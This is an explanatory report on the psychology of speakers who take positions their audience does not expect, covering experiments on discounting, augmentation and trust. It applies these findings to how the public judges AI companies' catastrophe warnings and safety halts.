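# How Audience Expectations Decide Whether Warnings and Halts by AI Companies Are Believed

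## What an unexpected position is and why it depends on the audience

Speakers often gain trust when they take a position their audience did not expect from them, especially one that seems to go against their own interest. Psychologists have studied this *unexpected-position effect* since at least the 1960s. It now matters to AI companies. Their leaders warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and the companies have recently begun to stop some of their own work on safety grounds. Whether anyone believes them depends partly on which position the audience had expected and who it thought would profit.

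### One statement, two readers

In December 2008 Paul Foster, head of the Texas oil refiner Western Refining, told a magazine that the United States should raise its federal gasoline tax in steps from 18.4 cents a gallon to $2 or more. Fortune's *This oil man favors a gas-tax hike* (2008) treated the interview as a curiosity, because the oil business was known for its "fervent" opposition to such taxes. Foster conceded that the idea was "not necessarily good for our business long term", and said this was why he had said little about it in public, though he had held the view for a long time.

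Suppose two people read the interview today. A motorist who assumes that oil companies fight fuel taxes looks for something Foster stands to gain and finds nothing. She concludes that he means what he says and may have a point. An energy analyst has watched large oil companies endorse carbon taxes for years and thinks he knows why. An oil executive's support for a fuel tax doesn't surprise him, so he doesn't change his mind.

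Some evidence supports the analyst. Naef (2023), in *The Impossible Love of Fossil Fuel Companies for Carbon Taxes*, searched the public communications of the 100 largest oil and gas companies for their views on a carbon tax, which charges each fuel according to the carbon dioxide it gives off. Among the 50 largest, 31% were in favor and 9% against, so 78% of those that took a position supported the tax. He found no position for the other 60%. Naef suggests several reasons why companies might benefit from supporting a tax. Coal gives off more carbon dioxide than gas, so a tax of $250 a ton would add about $86 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal but only $50 to one from gas, and some coal customers would switch to gas. People also keep heating their homes and driving their cars when fuel gets more expensive, so the companies may expect to lose few sales. And if governments never agree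 on a tax, the companies that supported one will never have to pay it.

Little of this applies to Foster. A gasoline tax doesn't help a refiner undercut coal, and the smaller companies in Naef's sample leaned the other way on carbon taxes, with 13% for and 31% against. So the analyst may be wrong about Foster's interest. But the mistake wouldn't change how the analyst judges the statement, because he weighs it by the interest he thinks Foster has.

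An *expectation* here is the probability that an audience assigns, before hearing the message, to the speaker taking a certain position. Foster *disconfirms* the motorist's expectation and *confirms* the analyst's. Each expectation rests on a belief about the *direction of interest*, meaning whether the speaker gains or loses by taking the position.

### Discounting and augmentation

An audience can expect a biased statement for two reasons. Wood (1978) explained both in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, drawing on experiments she had run with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. A *knowledge bias* is the audience's belief that a speaker's background has distorted what the speaker knows. Foster had spent his whole career in the energy industry, so a reader might suppose that he had only ever seen the industry's side. A *reporting bias* is the audience's belief that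 a speaker is unwilling to say what they really think, for example to please listeners. In front of a hall full of refinery workers, Foster might keep quiet about a tax that threatened their jobs. An audience that suspects either bias may think the speaker is wrong, but only a suspected reporting bias makes it doubt his honesty.

Either suspicion gives the audience a cause for the statement other than the facts. Wood connected how the audience then judges the statement to two principles of the psychologist Harold Kelley, *discounting* and *augmentation*. The analyst discounts, giving less weight to the facts as the cause of the statement because another cause, such as self-interest, would also explain it. The motorist augments, giving more weight to the facts because the speaker made the statement despite pressure to say otherwise.

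People reason like this about much else besides speakers. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining away, augmentation, and the assumption of independence*, give the example of a tropical fever that three kinds of mosquito carry. A patient who has the fever and learns that one kind bit him has less reason to suspect the other two. If he learns that it did not bite him, he has more. They model this with a standard formula, the noisy-or, in which the chance of an effect is one minus the chance that every cause present fails to produce it:

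P(effect) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

Each v is the chance that one of the causes present would produce the effect on its own, and λ covers any cause not on the list.

Invented numbers can show how this affects a reader's response to Foster's statement. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that a higher fuel tax is good policy. If it is, that alone has an 80% chance of leading an oil executive to call for it. If the company would profit from the tax, that alone also has an 80% chance of doing so, and all other causes, such as a whim or a wish to seem interesting, have a 10% chance. A reader who is sure that the company would profit then puts the chance of the statement at 96% if the tax is good policy and 82% if it is not. Because these chances are so close, the statement raises the reader's confidence in the tax only to 54%. A reader who thinks the company has nothing to gain or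 lose puts the chances at 82% and 10%, so the statement raises that reader's confidence to 89%.

The formula covers only causes that make the effect more likely, so it can't account for pressure against making a statement. If such pressure cut the 82% to 41% and the 10% to 1%, a reader who believed the executive had spoken despite it would end at 98%.

| What the reader thinks the tax would do to the company | Expectation that the executive will call for it | Belief that the tax is good policy, after he does |
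| --- | --- | --- |
| Help it | 89% | 54% |
| Make no difference | 46% | 89% |
| Hurt it | 21% | 98% |

The gain in the last row depends on pressure discouraging idle talk more than it discourages statements made with conviction. If pressure reduced the chances of both by the same proportion, the reader would learn nothing extra from knowing that the executive had defied it.

Real people follow this arithmetic only roughly. According to Cruz and colleagues, they discount less than probability theory requires, so a real analyst might well finish above 54%. Wood also predicted that augmentation would fail when the audience finds the position unacceptable. Someone who thinks fuel taxes are absurd is more likely to suspect Foster of a hidden motive than to believe Foster has a good argument.

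### Two conditions

The effect appears only if the audience sees an interest at stake and expects the speaker to follow it. These conditions draw on Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), who found in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* that surprise did not raise trust when speakers sacrificed no interest of their own.

Suppose Foster had instead told the magazine that his city ought to restore its old theater, a matter in which he had no interest at stake. Few readers would have expected an oil man to bring this up, but none would think him more honest for it, since he had no temptation to resist. They might well believe him, but only as much as they would believe any bystander who knew the building. This case belongs in the middle row of the table.

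Now put the interest back and take away the expectation that he will follow it. Suppose Foster had repeated his call every month since 2008. Readers would still agree that the tax hurts his company, but they would know him as the oil man who wants the tax, and one more interview would only confirm it. Whatever credit he earned, he earned early. His fame might even begin to count against him. *Fortune* called Foster a maverick, and a man whom magazines interview because he defies his industry has a reason to go on defying it. (The real Foster said that he had no plans to go on the road and sell the idea.)

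### Improbable statements, felt surprise and costly acts

Low probability alone does not make a statement surprising or informative. If Foster had asked for a tax of $2.13 a gallon, no reader would have predicted the figure, but none would have been surprised by it. The philosophical paper *What Makes Something Surprising?* uses the length of its own abstract, exactly 190 words, as an example. The reader had no reason to expect that number but does not find it surprising. An improbable statement is informative about the tax only if the speaker was more likely to make it if the tax is good policy than if it is not.

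Felt surprise is a reaction in the listener, but specialists use the word "surprise" for different things. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions, some of which measure how badly a prediction failed and others how far an observation moved a belief. In one example, someone expects a sunny morning because of the forecast but opens the curtains to fresh snow. The surprise could be that the prediction failed or that the forecast now deserves less trust. The *update* is a measure of the second kind, namely how far a message moves the audience's belief.

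A surprising statement may change a different belief from the one the speaker was trying to change. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, argue that an observation surprises people when it undermines the model they were using and points to some other cause. The motorist has to revise her view of Foster. She might decide that fuel taxes are wise, that Foster is unusually honest, or that he is about to sell his refineries. In the last case, he has surprised her just as much without persuading her of anything.

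An act is costly because of what the speaker gives up, regardless of how the audience feels about it. CSET, a security and technology research center at Georgetown University, applies the term *costly signal* to promises and threats that the sender would lose money, reputation or political standing by abandoning. The term also covers commitments whose costs the sender accepts from the start. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a country that mobilizes its troops in a crisis. Mobilizing is expensive, so other governments learn that the country is willing to pay something to get its way. But the cost has to be high enough to deter a bluffer, because an aggressive government will accept the cost of appearing peaceful for a while if it stands to gain enough.

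ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax was unexpected, at least at first, and the company gave up very little by offering it. Its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed such a tax in January 2009, the month after Foster's interview, and remarked that a businessman finds it hard to speak well of any new tax. Yet the company never pushed hard for one, as Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Support of a Tax on Carbon* recounts. In 2021 Greenpeace activists posing as headhunters recorded Keith McCoy, one of the company's senior lobbyists, discussing the tax. Volcovici (2021), in *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*, reported McCoy's claim that Exxon backed the tax in public because it would never win enough political support to pass. "But it gives us a talking point," McCoy said. The chief executive by then, Darren Woods, disavowed the remarks and apologized within hours,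 according to HuffPost. If McCoy was right, anyone who trusted Tillerson more for speaking against his interest was giving him credit for a sacrifice that Exxon never expected to make.

An act can also be costly without surprising anyone. If a court orders a company to clean up an oil spill, the company may spend a great deal of money on the cleanup, but the public learns only that it obeys court orders.

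### Warnings and halts by AI companies

This report concerns the AI companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Patell and Guest note that several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work. Their leaders have also warned for years that such systems could lead to catastrophe. In 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

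AI companies resemble Foster in calling attention to the harm that their own product might do, but they do it repeatedly, like the imaginary Foster who gives the same interview every month. People also disagree about whether the warnings hurt the companies by frightening customers and inviting regulation, or help them by advertising how powerful the product is.

A *halt*, which goes further than a warning, is a company's decision to stop training, testing or releasing a model for stated safety reasons, either temporarily or indefinitely. OpenAI announced two in 2026. Unlike a speech, a halt makes the company lose working time, but the public has to judge from outside how much it lost and whether it gained something in return.

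Has the public heard so many warnings over the years that it now expects them and learns nothing new from another one? And when a company halts, does its credibility depend on what it actually gives up or on what the public believes it gives up?

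## Experiments that measured what listeners expected

Both questions depend on what an audience expected before it heard the message, which psychologists have ways to measure. Most of their experiments are based on the *attributional analysis of persuasion*, a theory that Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken proposed in 1975 and later developed with Wendy Wood. Listeners can have several kinds of expectation about a message. Petty and colleagues think the most studied is perhaps the expectation about which side the speaker will take, but few of the researchers who studied it asked listeners what they expected.

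### From a fact about the speaker to a change of opinion

Suppose a voter learns that a candidate for mayor used to work as a lawyer for industry. She expects him to side with the local factory against tighter pollution rules. After he gives his speech, she considers whether he said what he did because of his background, the people in the hall or the facts of the case. She uses her answer to judge how biased he is, and that judgment determines how far she changes her own mind.

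Wood points out in her thesis that the voter uses what she knows about the candidate's old job twice. Before the speech, it helps the voter predict what he will say, and afterwards it helps her explain why he said it. She gives his message less weight (discounting) if he defends the factory and more weight (augmentation) if he attacks it.

On this account, a failed prediction persuades because it rules out the explanation the listener had ready, not because it is surprising in itself. The theory also assumes that the facts are then the only plausible explanation left for the message. That assumption is fairly safe in an experiment, where the listener knows two or three things about an invented speaker. In a real town, the voter might have heard that the candidate fell out with the factory's owner, which could be another explanation for it.

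### The candidate and the river

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested the theory on students in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). The students read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the problem so evenly that the students started out neutral. The students then read a speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

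Every student read the same speech, but the descriptions of the candidate and his audience varied. Students were told about his background, his audience or both. Some learned that he had worked for environmental interests, and others that he had worked for industry. Some learned that he was speaking to the company's workers, and others that he was speaking to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, notes that this design varies the expectation but not the message, so better arguments can't explain a difference in persuasion.

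The speech persuaded students more when it contradicted what they expected, whether the expectation came from the candidate's background or from his audience. But their opinion of him differed depending on which of the two it came from.

When the former environmental lawyer gave the environmental speech, students thought that his background strongly influenced what he said and that he meant it. They suspected a knowledge bias, since a man who has spent years on one side of pollution cases may honestly believe a lopsided version of the facts.

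When the candidate told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, students attributed what he said to the audience and judged him insincere. They suspected a reporting bias, because he might have said the same thing regardless of what he thought about the river.

A speaker can clear himself of one suspicion and still face the other. If the environmental lawyer gave his speech to the company's workers, nobody could accuse him of pandering, but he might still have a one-sided view of the river. A courageous speech shows that the speaker believes what he says. To show that he also knows what he is talking about, he needs a background that would have pushed him toward the opposite conclusion, or evidence that listeners can check.

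The data did not support one step of the theory, that students would give the facts more credit when the candidate disconfirmed their expectations. They rated the importance of "facts" to his position about the same either way. Wood did find the difference in her thesis, where she asked about "factual evidence" instead, and she thinks the wording explains the discrepancy. She may be right, but this step is supposed to connect surprise with persuasion, and it would be more convincing if the result didn't depend on the wording of the question.

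### Asking a separate group

Wood recruited 487 women from psychology courses for her thesis and set aside 120 who had no clear opinion on whether the university should restrict pornography on campus. Of the rest, 288 read two interviews with an invented student called Jim H. In one version of the first interview, Jim was a Unitarian who supported abortion and opposed all censorship. In another, he was a Catholic who opposed abortion and thought some principles mattered more than free speech. A control group learned nothing about his views.

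In the second interview, which was about pornography, Jim always opposed the reader's own position, either firmly or with some hesitation. His evidence changed to fit his side, with Scandinavian figures showing that sex crimes had fallen since legalization in one version and risen in the other.

The remaining 79 students read about Jim, but not what he said about pornography, and rated how likely he was to take a given position on a 15-point scale. Positions that fitted his views on free speech averaged 12.04, and those that didn't averaged 4.1. If the scale ran evenly from impossible to certain, these ratings would be probabilities of about 79% and 22%, though Wood didn't ask for percentages.

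Wood had good reason to measure expectations in a separate group. Readers who had just written down a prediction might pay unusual attention to whether it came true, and readers asked afterwards might misremember what they had expected. The separate group also rated Jim's character before he had said anything about pornography. They rated both versions of him about equally, except that the Jim who opposed censorship seemed slightly more open-minded. So if readers of the second interview judged him differently, a preference for Unitarians over Catholics was not the reason.

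Here is how readers judged Jim afterwards, depending on whether he had disconfirmed their expectation, confirmed it or given them nothing to base one on:

| Measure | Disconfirmed compared with confirmed | Disconfirmed compared with control | Confirmed compared with control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual evidence influenced his position | More | More | No clear difference |
| He was unbiased | More | Slightly more | No clear difference |
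| He was objective | More | No clear difference | Less |
| He was sincere | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Readers moved toward his position | Slightly more | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The row on sincerity fits the mayor experiment. Wood gave readers reason to suspect only a knowledge bias, and they didn't think Jim was a liar in any version.

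When Jim took the unexpected side, readers still guessed that his private opinion was closer to the middle than his words suggested. They seem to have settled on a position between what he said and what they would have predicted.

Wood's prediction about unacceptable positions failed. Expectations mattered about as much when Jim argued firmly against the reader's own view as when he hesitated. Wood suggests that her students, who rated the topic's importance near the middle of the scale, may not have cared enough about it to reject even a firm position outright.

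A position can also be extreme compared with what listeners expected the speaker to say, regardless of their own views. Nemecek describes an experiment with statements about the Watergate scandal in which unexpected statements persuaded more than expected ones, but the most unexpected lost some of their advantage. The researchers suspected that readers had begun to doubt that the speaker had really said them. Misquotation is another way to explain a statement without concluding that the facts led the speaker to make it.

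### How much reached the listener's opinion

Wood examined the theory's steps with a path analysis, a series of regressions that predict each step from the ones before it. The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the students differed from one another. Among students whose expectation Jim had contradicted, those who rated the influence of factual evidence one standard deviation higher rated him 0.24 standard deviations less biased. Those who rated him one standard deviation less biased moved 0.40 standard deviations further toward his position.

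Multiplying the two coefficients suggests that a one-standard-deviation increase in how much readers credited the evidence for Jim's position went with only about a tenth of a standard deviation more opinion change. As the theory predicts, readers' explanations of his position had no clear connection with their opinions except through the judgment of bias. That judgment and the number of his arguments they remembered together accounted for 21% of the variation in opinion change when he disconfirmed expectations and 10% when he confirmed them.

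In the control group, readers' explanations did not predict how biased they thought Jim was. This also supports the theory, because these readers had no background information about Jim on which to base their explanations.

However, the path analysis can't show which judgment came first, because readers gave their new opinions and their ratings of Jim on the same questionnaire. His arguments might have persuaded some readers, who then concluded that he was unbiased. That would produce the same correlation.

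The thesis contradicts itself about which Jim changed more minds. A sentence in the results says it was the one who confirmed expectations, but the discussion says it was the one who disconfirmed them. The discussion is almost certainly right. Wood and Eagly published a revised version in 1981 as *Stages in the Analysis of Persuasive Messages*, and Nemecek reports that the speaker in that paper was more persuasive when he disconfirmed expectations. Wood also writes in a footnote to the thesis that the effect became significant under a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and she had predicted that disconfirming would help.

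Either way, the effect was small. Chance alone would produce differences in opinion change this large among the three groups about 8% of the time. Her figures imply that the group readers were in accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how far their opinions moved. In the invented example of Paul Foster's fuel tax, a reader who had given Foster a 21% chance of making his statement went from 50% to 98% confidence after hearing it. Judging by the separate group's ratings, Wood's readers were about as surprised, but their opinions hardly moved.

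Neither version of Jim differed clearly from the control in persuasiveness, so the experiment can't show whether he gained by surprising people or lost by being predictable. The other measures don't settle the question because they suggest both. Readers credited the unexpected Jim with more attention to evidence than the control, and they rated the predictable Jim less objective than the control.

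Part of the problem may be that people have expectations about strangers too. Stan Kaplowitz and Edward Fink, whose hypothesis Nemecek set out to test, suggested in 1983 that listeners who know nothing about a speaker expect the view that is normal in their culture, so listeners who consider themselves typical expect the speaker to agree with them. Jim never agreed with his readers, so he may have surprised the control group as well. Wood had only enough raters (79, in groups of 9 to 11) to cover the versions in which Jim's views were known, so she apparently had no rating of what students expected from him when they knew nothing about him.

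### Counting chapel services

Nemecek measured what students expected of every speaker he used, in a unit they all understood, the number of required chapel services. The 183 participants came from one dormitory at a small religious college that required students to attend two services a week. A control group said how many services they would require themselves and how many they thought each of four people would require. The other students read a recommendation from one of those four people and then gave their own number.

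The control group wanted 1.9 services a week on average. They expected recommendations of 3.9 from a leader of the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian movement, 2.7 from a long-serving faculty member, 1.8 from a student representative and 0.3 from a campaigner against organized religion. Each speaker's recommendation was either close to what students expected or well above it.

Nemecek wanted to separate two distances that earlier researchers had mixed up: the gap between the recommendation and what readers expected, and the gap between the recommendation and readers' own views. He predicted that only the gap from expectations would matter. That gap explained 1.8% of the variation in readers' final opinions, which was not statistically significant, and almost none once he accounted for the other gap. The gap from readers' own views explained about 4%.

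This looks like bad news for the unexpected-position effect, but Nemecek's surprises were mostly of the wrong kind to test it. The Moral Majority leader surprised students by asking for six services a week when they expected about four. He had gone further in the direction of his supposed bias, and his background explained a demand for six as easily as a demand for four. The attributional theory gives no reason to trust him more for that. (He did move students by more than half a service, further than any other speaker, perhaps simply because he asked for so much.)

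Only the campaigner against religion clearly argued against his own side, by recommending 1.9 services a week in the surprising version. But students already wanted 1.9, so their view would not have changed even if they had believed him completely. Nemecek's result is therefore better evidence about unexpected numbers than about speakers who argue against their own interest.

In a pilot survey, Nemecek had described the campaigner only as a recognized opponent of organized religion, and 36 students expected the man to require about one service a week. For the experiment, Nemecek added that the man wanted "In God We Trust" off the currency and God out of the Pledge of Allegiance. The control group expected him to require 0.3 services a week. That group was made up of different students, surveyed later, so the added description may not account for all of the drop. Still, two groups at one small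 college gave answers that differed by a factor of more than three about what was meant to be the same man.

### Expectations that nobody checked

Most researchers had no such figures. In the best-known early experiment, *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had a convicted mobster and a prosecutor argue for more or less power for law enforcement. According to Nemecek, both were more credible and more persuasive when they argued against their own interest. When both argued for stronger law enforcement, the mobster was slightly more persuasive than the prosecutor, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

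The example of a mobster who asks for stronger police works because almost every reader expects a mobster to want the opposite, and because he has no obvious reason to lie. Researchers can assume that expectation without a survey, but with a less notorious speaker, their guess about what readers expect could easily be wrong.

In 1968 Gary Koeske and William Crano compared speakers who said what people expected of them with a control speaker of whom people expected nothing in particular. According to Wood, the predictable speakers were slightly less credible than the control speaker but just as persuasive. She counts this study among those that did not always find the predicted effects.

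Wood complains that few of these researchers measured what their audiences expected. When an experiment failed, the rest couldn't tell whether surprise had no effect or nobody had been surprised. Few asked listeners why they thought the speaker had taken the position, so even a successful experiment left open whether the theory explained the result correctly.

The complaint matters more when a speaker's reputation has changed. In 2008 a psychologist could safely have labeled Foster an oil man who defied expectations by supporting a fuel tax. For the imaginary Foster who calls for the tax every month, that label would soon be out of date. A psychologist who still used it would probably find little or no effect and might wrongly conclude that people don't care whether speakers argue against their own interests.

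An AI executive who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe appears to resemble the mobster who wants stronger police. Whether the executive surprises anyone depends on what people would predict today, which the old experiments can't show. Researchers would have to describe the executive, without the warning, to a separate group from the same public and ask how likely the executive was to take each position. They would have to repeat this after every few years of warnings, or after a single famous one.

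Researchers would need more than the average rating, because it can hide a split in the group. Suppose half the group rated a warning at 14 on Wood's scale and the other half at 2. The average would be 8, the same as if everyone had been unsure, but the warning would greatly surprise one half and not the other. If the researchers pooled everyone's reactions, they might see only a weak effect that described neither half.

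## Why surprise alone does not produce trust

Measuring what an audience expected shows how surprising a speaker was, but not whether the surprise made the audience trust the speaker more. Petty and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had confused surprise with arguing against one's own interest. A candidate who lectures factory workers about pollution surprises them but also risks losing their votes, and listeners might trust him for either reason. The researchers claimed that every speaker who had defied expectations in these experiments, from the mobster onward, had also argued against his own interest. That was true of the best-known cases, but it is a little too sweeping, since Wood's Jim H. had nothing obvious to gain or lose from his views on pornography.

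To separate surprise from self-sacrifice, the study used a speaker who was surprising because he argued against the interest of a group he belonged to.

### Bill Johnston's scholarship

Sixty-six students at Ohio State University read the opening paragraph of a letter about who should receive free tuition at the University of Iowa, supposedly written by a student named Bill Johnston. A fact sheet listed Johnston as Black and showed that his parents hadn't attended his university. All the readers were White and none were children of Ohio State alumni, so they had no stake in the matter.

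Some readers learned that only one student could win the scholarship and that Bill was a finalist. He wrote either that he deserved it most or that another finalist did. Other readers learned that the scholarships would go to the members of one group, and Bill wrote that they should go either to minority students or to the children of alumni. Bill stated his position without giving reasons, so readers couldn't judge him by the quality of his arguments.

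On scales from −3 to 3, readers rated their surprise and then how trustworthy, sincere and honest Bill seemed. The table combines the last three ratings into one.

| Who Bill says should get free tuition | Surprise | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Himself | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| David Matthews | 2.13 | 1.86 |
| Minority students | −1.26 | 1.36 |
| Children of alumni | 1.56 | 0.87 |

Readers trusted Bill more when he gave up his own claim, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 4% of the time. They trusted him slightly less when he broke with his group by arguing for the children of alumni instead of minority students, though this difference could easily be chance. Yet breaking with his group raised surprise by 2.8 points, while giving up his own claim raised it by only 1.6. If surprise were enough to produce trust, breaking with his group should have gained Bill at least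 as much trust as giving up his claim did.

Readers also explained in their own words why Bill had written the letter. About 39% of those who saw him recommend Matthews called him selfless or something similar, and 20% of those who saw him recommend himself called him selfish. The groups were small, so these percentages represent only about seven people and three people, respectively. Readers who called him selfless tended to trust him more. When the scholarships were for a group, nobody called him selfless or selfish, and readers mentioned character traits of any kind less than a third as often.

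Petty and colleagues suggest that a person who argues against his group seems both unselfish and disloyal, and that the two impressions may cancel out. But they don't report how many readers called Bill disloyal. Since readers mentioned so few traits, many may simply not have formed a clear impression of him.

The table suggests another possible reason. Readers trusted Bill more when he argued for minority students than when he argued for himself, although the researchers didn't test that difference separately. If arguing for his group lost him little trust, he had less to regain by arguing against it.

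Bill also had something of his own to lose in the group version. He would presumably have qualified for free tuition under a program for minority students, so by favoring the children of alumni he gave up his own place along with everyone else's. Readers either missed this or didn't think of it as a personal sacrifice. A speaker may get credit for a sacrifice only if the audience sees that he is the one making it.

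The researchers worried that any writer who favored the children of alumni might seem odd, whatever group he came from, so they asked another 48 students to judge a writer who was either a Black student whose parents weren't alumni or a White student whose parents were. The writer argued either for his own group or for the other one. Arguing for the other group was again much more surprising (0.67 against −2.04), but the trust ratings were almost identical, at 1.42 and 1.38.

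These ratings mostly concern honesty, so they could easily miss a suspected knowledge bias. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) point out in *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* that consumers distinguish biased sources from untrustworthy ones. Like Jim H., Bill might have seemed less biased without seeming more sincere, but the researchers didn't ask about bias.

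### What surprised readers do with the arguments

In a second experiment, 288 students read a full article by a student at another university. It proposed free tuition for either minority students or the children of alumni, in return for two years in a university service program. The writer belonged either to the group he favored or to the other group. The article gave either strong arguments (for example, that the university could spend the savings on outstanding professors and researchers) or weak ones (for example, that it could spend them on paint, lawn mowers and shrubbery).

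Petty and colleagues used the two sets of arguments to find out how carefully people were reading. Someone who reads closely will find the shrubbery unconvincing, while someone who skims will react to both articles in much the same way. A wider gap between the two therefore indicates closer reading. The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys thinking, and divided readers at the midpoint. These are the average attitudes toward the program on a nine-point scale:

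| Readers | Writer's position | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Expected | 5.04 | 4.83 | 0.21 |
| All | Unexpected | 5.94 | 4.65 | 1.29 |
| Enjoy thinking less | Expected | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Enjoy thinking less | Unexpected | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |
| Enjoy thinking more | Expected | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
| Enjoy thinking more | Unexpected | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |

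Strong arguments were hardly more persuasive than weak ones when the writer favored his own group. The difference was six times as large when he favored the other group. Nearly all of that increase came from readers who get less enjoyment from thinking. The others examined the arguments whether or not the writer surprised them.

Surprise could therefore help or hurt the writer. Among readers who enjoy thinking less than others do, an unexpected position raised support by about one point if the arguments were strong and lowered it by almost as much if they were weak.

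Trust, by contrast, made some people read less carefully. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, ran three experiments in which they made a speaker seem honest, either by describing his past honesty or by having him defy expectations. People who were less fond of thinking then paid less attention to the quality of the arguments, while those who were fonder of it read just as carefully. In a preliminary study, honesty was the trait that people most closely associated with an accurate message, so a reader who wants to save effort can assume that an honest speaker is probably right without weighing the arguments.

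Both kinds of speaker surprise their audience, but the audience has a ready explanation for only one of them. A reader who thinks "he gave up his scholarship, so he must mean it" may accept weak arguments along with strong ones. A reader who thinks "why would he say that?" looks to the arguments for the answer. *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* reports two further experiments that fit this account. People examined a message more closely when the speaker had an unexpected combination of traits, such as levels of honesty and expertise that didn't match.

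This account combines results from separate experiments. Petty and colleagues measured surprise and trust in one group of students and close reading in another, and their second experiment had no version in which the writer gave up something of his own. They acknowledge that somebody should test all of this together. Until somebody does, it is a plausible inference that surprise causes the closer reading.

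Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe ran a more recent pair of experiments using news outlets instead of individual speakers. Petrova (2026) reports in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* that participants chose a liberal or conservative outlet, then read an article that contained false claims and had a slant that either matched or clashed with the outlet's. Partisans who read a clashing article reported more mental effort and rated the article less accurate.

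There are two problems with concluding from this that surprise led to closer reading. The questions about mental effort included one about how surprising the story was, so the researchers partly measured surprise twice. And most partisans presumably chose an outlet they agreed with, so a clashing article also contradicted their own views. Since no one read an accurate article, the experiments can't show whether readers caught the errors or just disliked the conclusion.

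### A Republican corrects a rumor

A politician who contradicts his party resembles Bill arguing against his group, and politicians sometimes seem to gain from it. In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health care plan spread a rumor that it would create "death panels" and require elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010, two months after the plan became law, the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested several ways of correcting this rumor (*Rumors and Health Care Reform*, 2015).

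He surveyed 1,701 American adults online. One group read no story, another read a news story with the rumor alone, and a third read the rumor with a correction citing the American Medical Association and AARP, an organization for older Americans. Two more groups read the corrected story with an added quotation from either Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman, or John Isakson, a Republican senator. Both had helped draft the provision that gave rise to the rumor. In a later check, people rated the two quotations about equally strong no matter which politician's name was on them.

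Berinsky focused on the 55% of people who passed two attention checks, because anyone who skimmed the story might miss the quotation at the end. He questioned many of them again about a week later. The table shows the percentage who rejected the euthanasia rumor.

| What people read | Everyone | Attentive readers | Reinterviewed readers, at first | Reinterviewed readers, a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
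| No story | 50% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Rumor only | 45% | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Rumor and nonpartisan correction | 57% | 60% | 58% | 51% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 61% | 53% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 68% | 58% |

The Republican did best in every column, but the evidence that he did better than the Democrat is weak. Among attentive readers, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between them about 15% of the time. In the full sample, adding the Republican to the nonpartisan correction had almost no effect. A week later, people who had read his correction rejected the rumor at about the same rate as those who had read nothing.

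The correction mostly affected people who were undecided. Among attentive readers, 36% of those who saw only the rumor weren't sure whether it was true, compared with 16% of those who also saw the Republican's correction. The share who believed the rumor hardly differed (17% and 15%).

The two politicians' corrections differed more clearly in their effect on support for the law itself. Support was 48% among people who read the Republican's correction and 37% among those who read the Democrat's. But it was 51% among people who had read no story, so the Republican's correction at best repaired the damage that the rumor had done.

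Democrats responded more to the Republican than to the Democrat, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people just follow their own side. However, there were too few Democrats in each group to be sure. Berinsky didn't ask anyone what they had expected Isakson to say, but he examined 52 evening news stories about death panels from 2009 to 2012. Only 10% included a Republican correcting the rumor, so most viewers would have had little reason to expect it.

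This does not necessarily contradict the scholarship experiments, because Berinsky measured belief in the rumor, not trust in the speaker. Readers may have trusted a Republican who defended a Democratic law. *When rumors take flight*, an MIT News article about Berinsky's later book, favors that explanation, describing such politicians as telling the truth at the expense of their own self-interest. Alternatively, the surprise may have made people read the correction more closely, which would also have led them to reject the rumor because the correction was accurate.

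Testing a badly argued correction would help to separate these explanations. If people trusted Isakson, they might accept it anyway, but if he only made them curious, they would notice that the arguments were poor. Some evidence suggests that trust matters for corrections. Ecker and Antonio (2021) found in two experiments that a retraction worked better when it came from a trustworthy source, while the source's expertise made no difference. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect.

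*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, leaves the same uncertainty. Before the 2022 midterm elections, the researchers showed Americans articles in which Republican judges and officials rejected Donald Trump's claims of voter fraud. Afterwards, 43.8% of Republicans who had read these articles accepted that Joe Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 32.5% of those who had read about something unrelated. Among Republicans given information about election security from a federal agency, along with a warning about false claims, the figure was 38.5%.

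The study can't show how much the speakers' party mattered, because no participants read the same statements from Democrats. Most effects of the Republicans' statements were too small to detect in surveys over the next few months. In Brazil, official information about election security did better than statements from Jair Bolsonaro's allies affirming the election he had lost, on four of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud, so a predictable speaker with something new to report can be at least as useful as an unexpected one.

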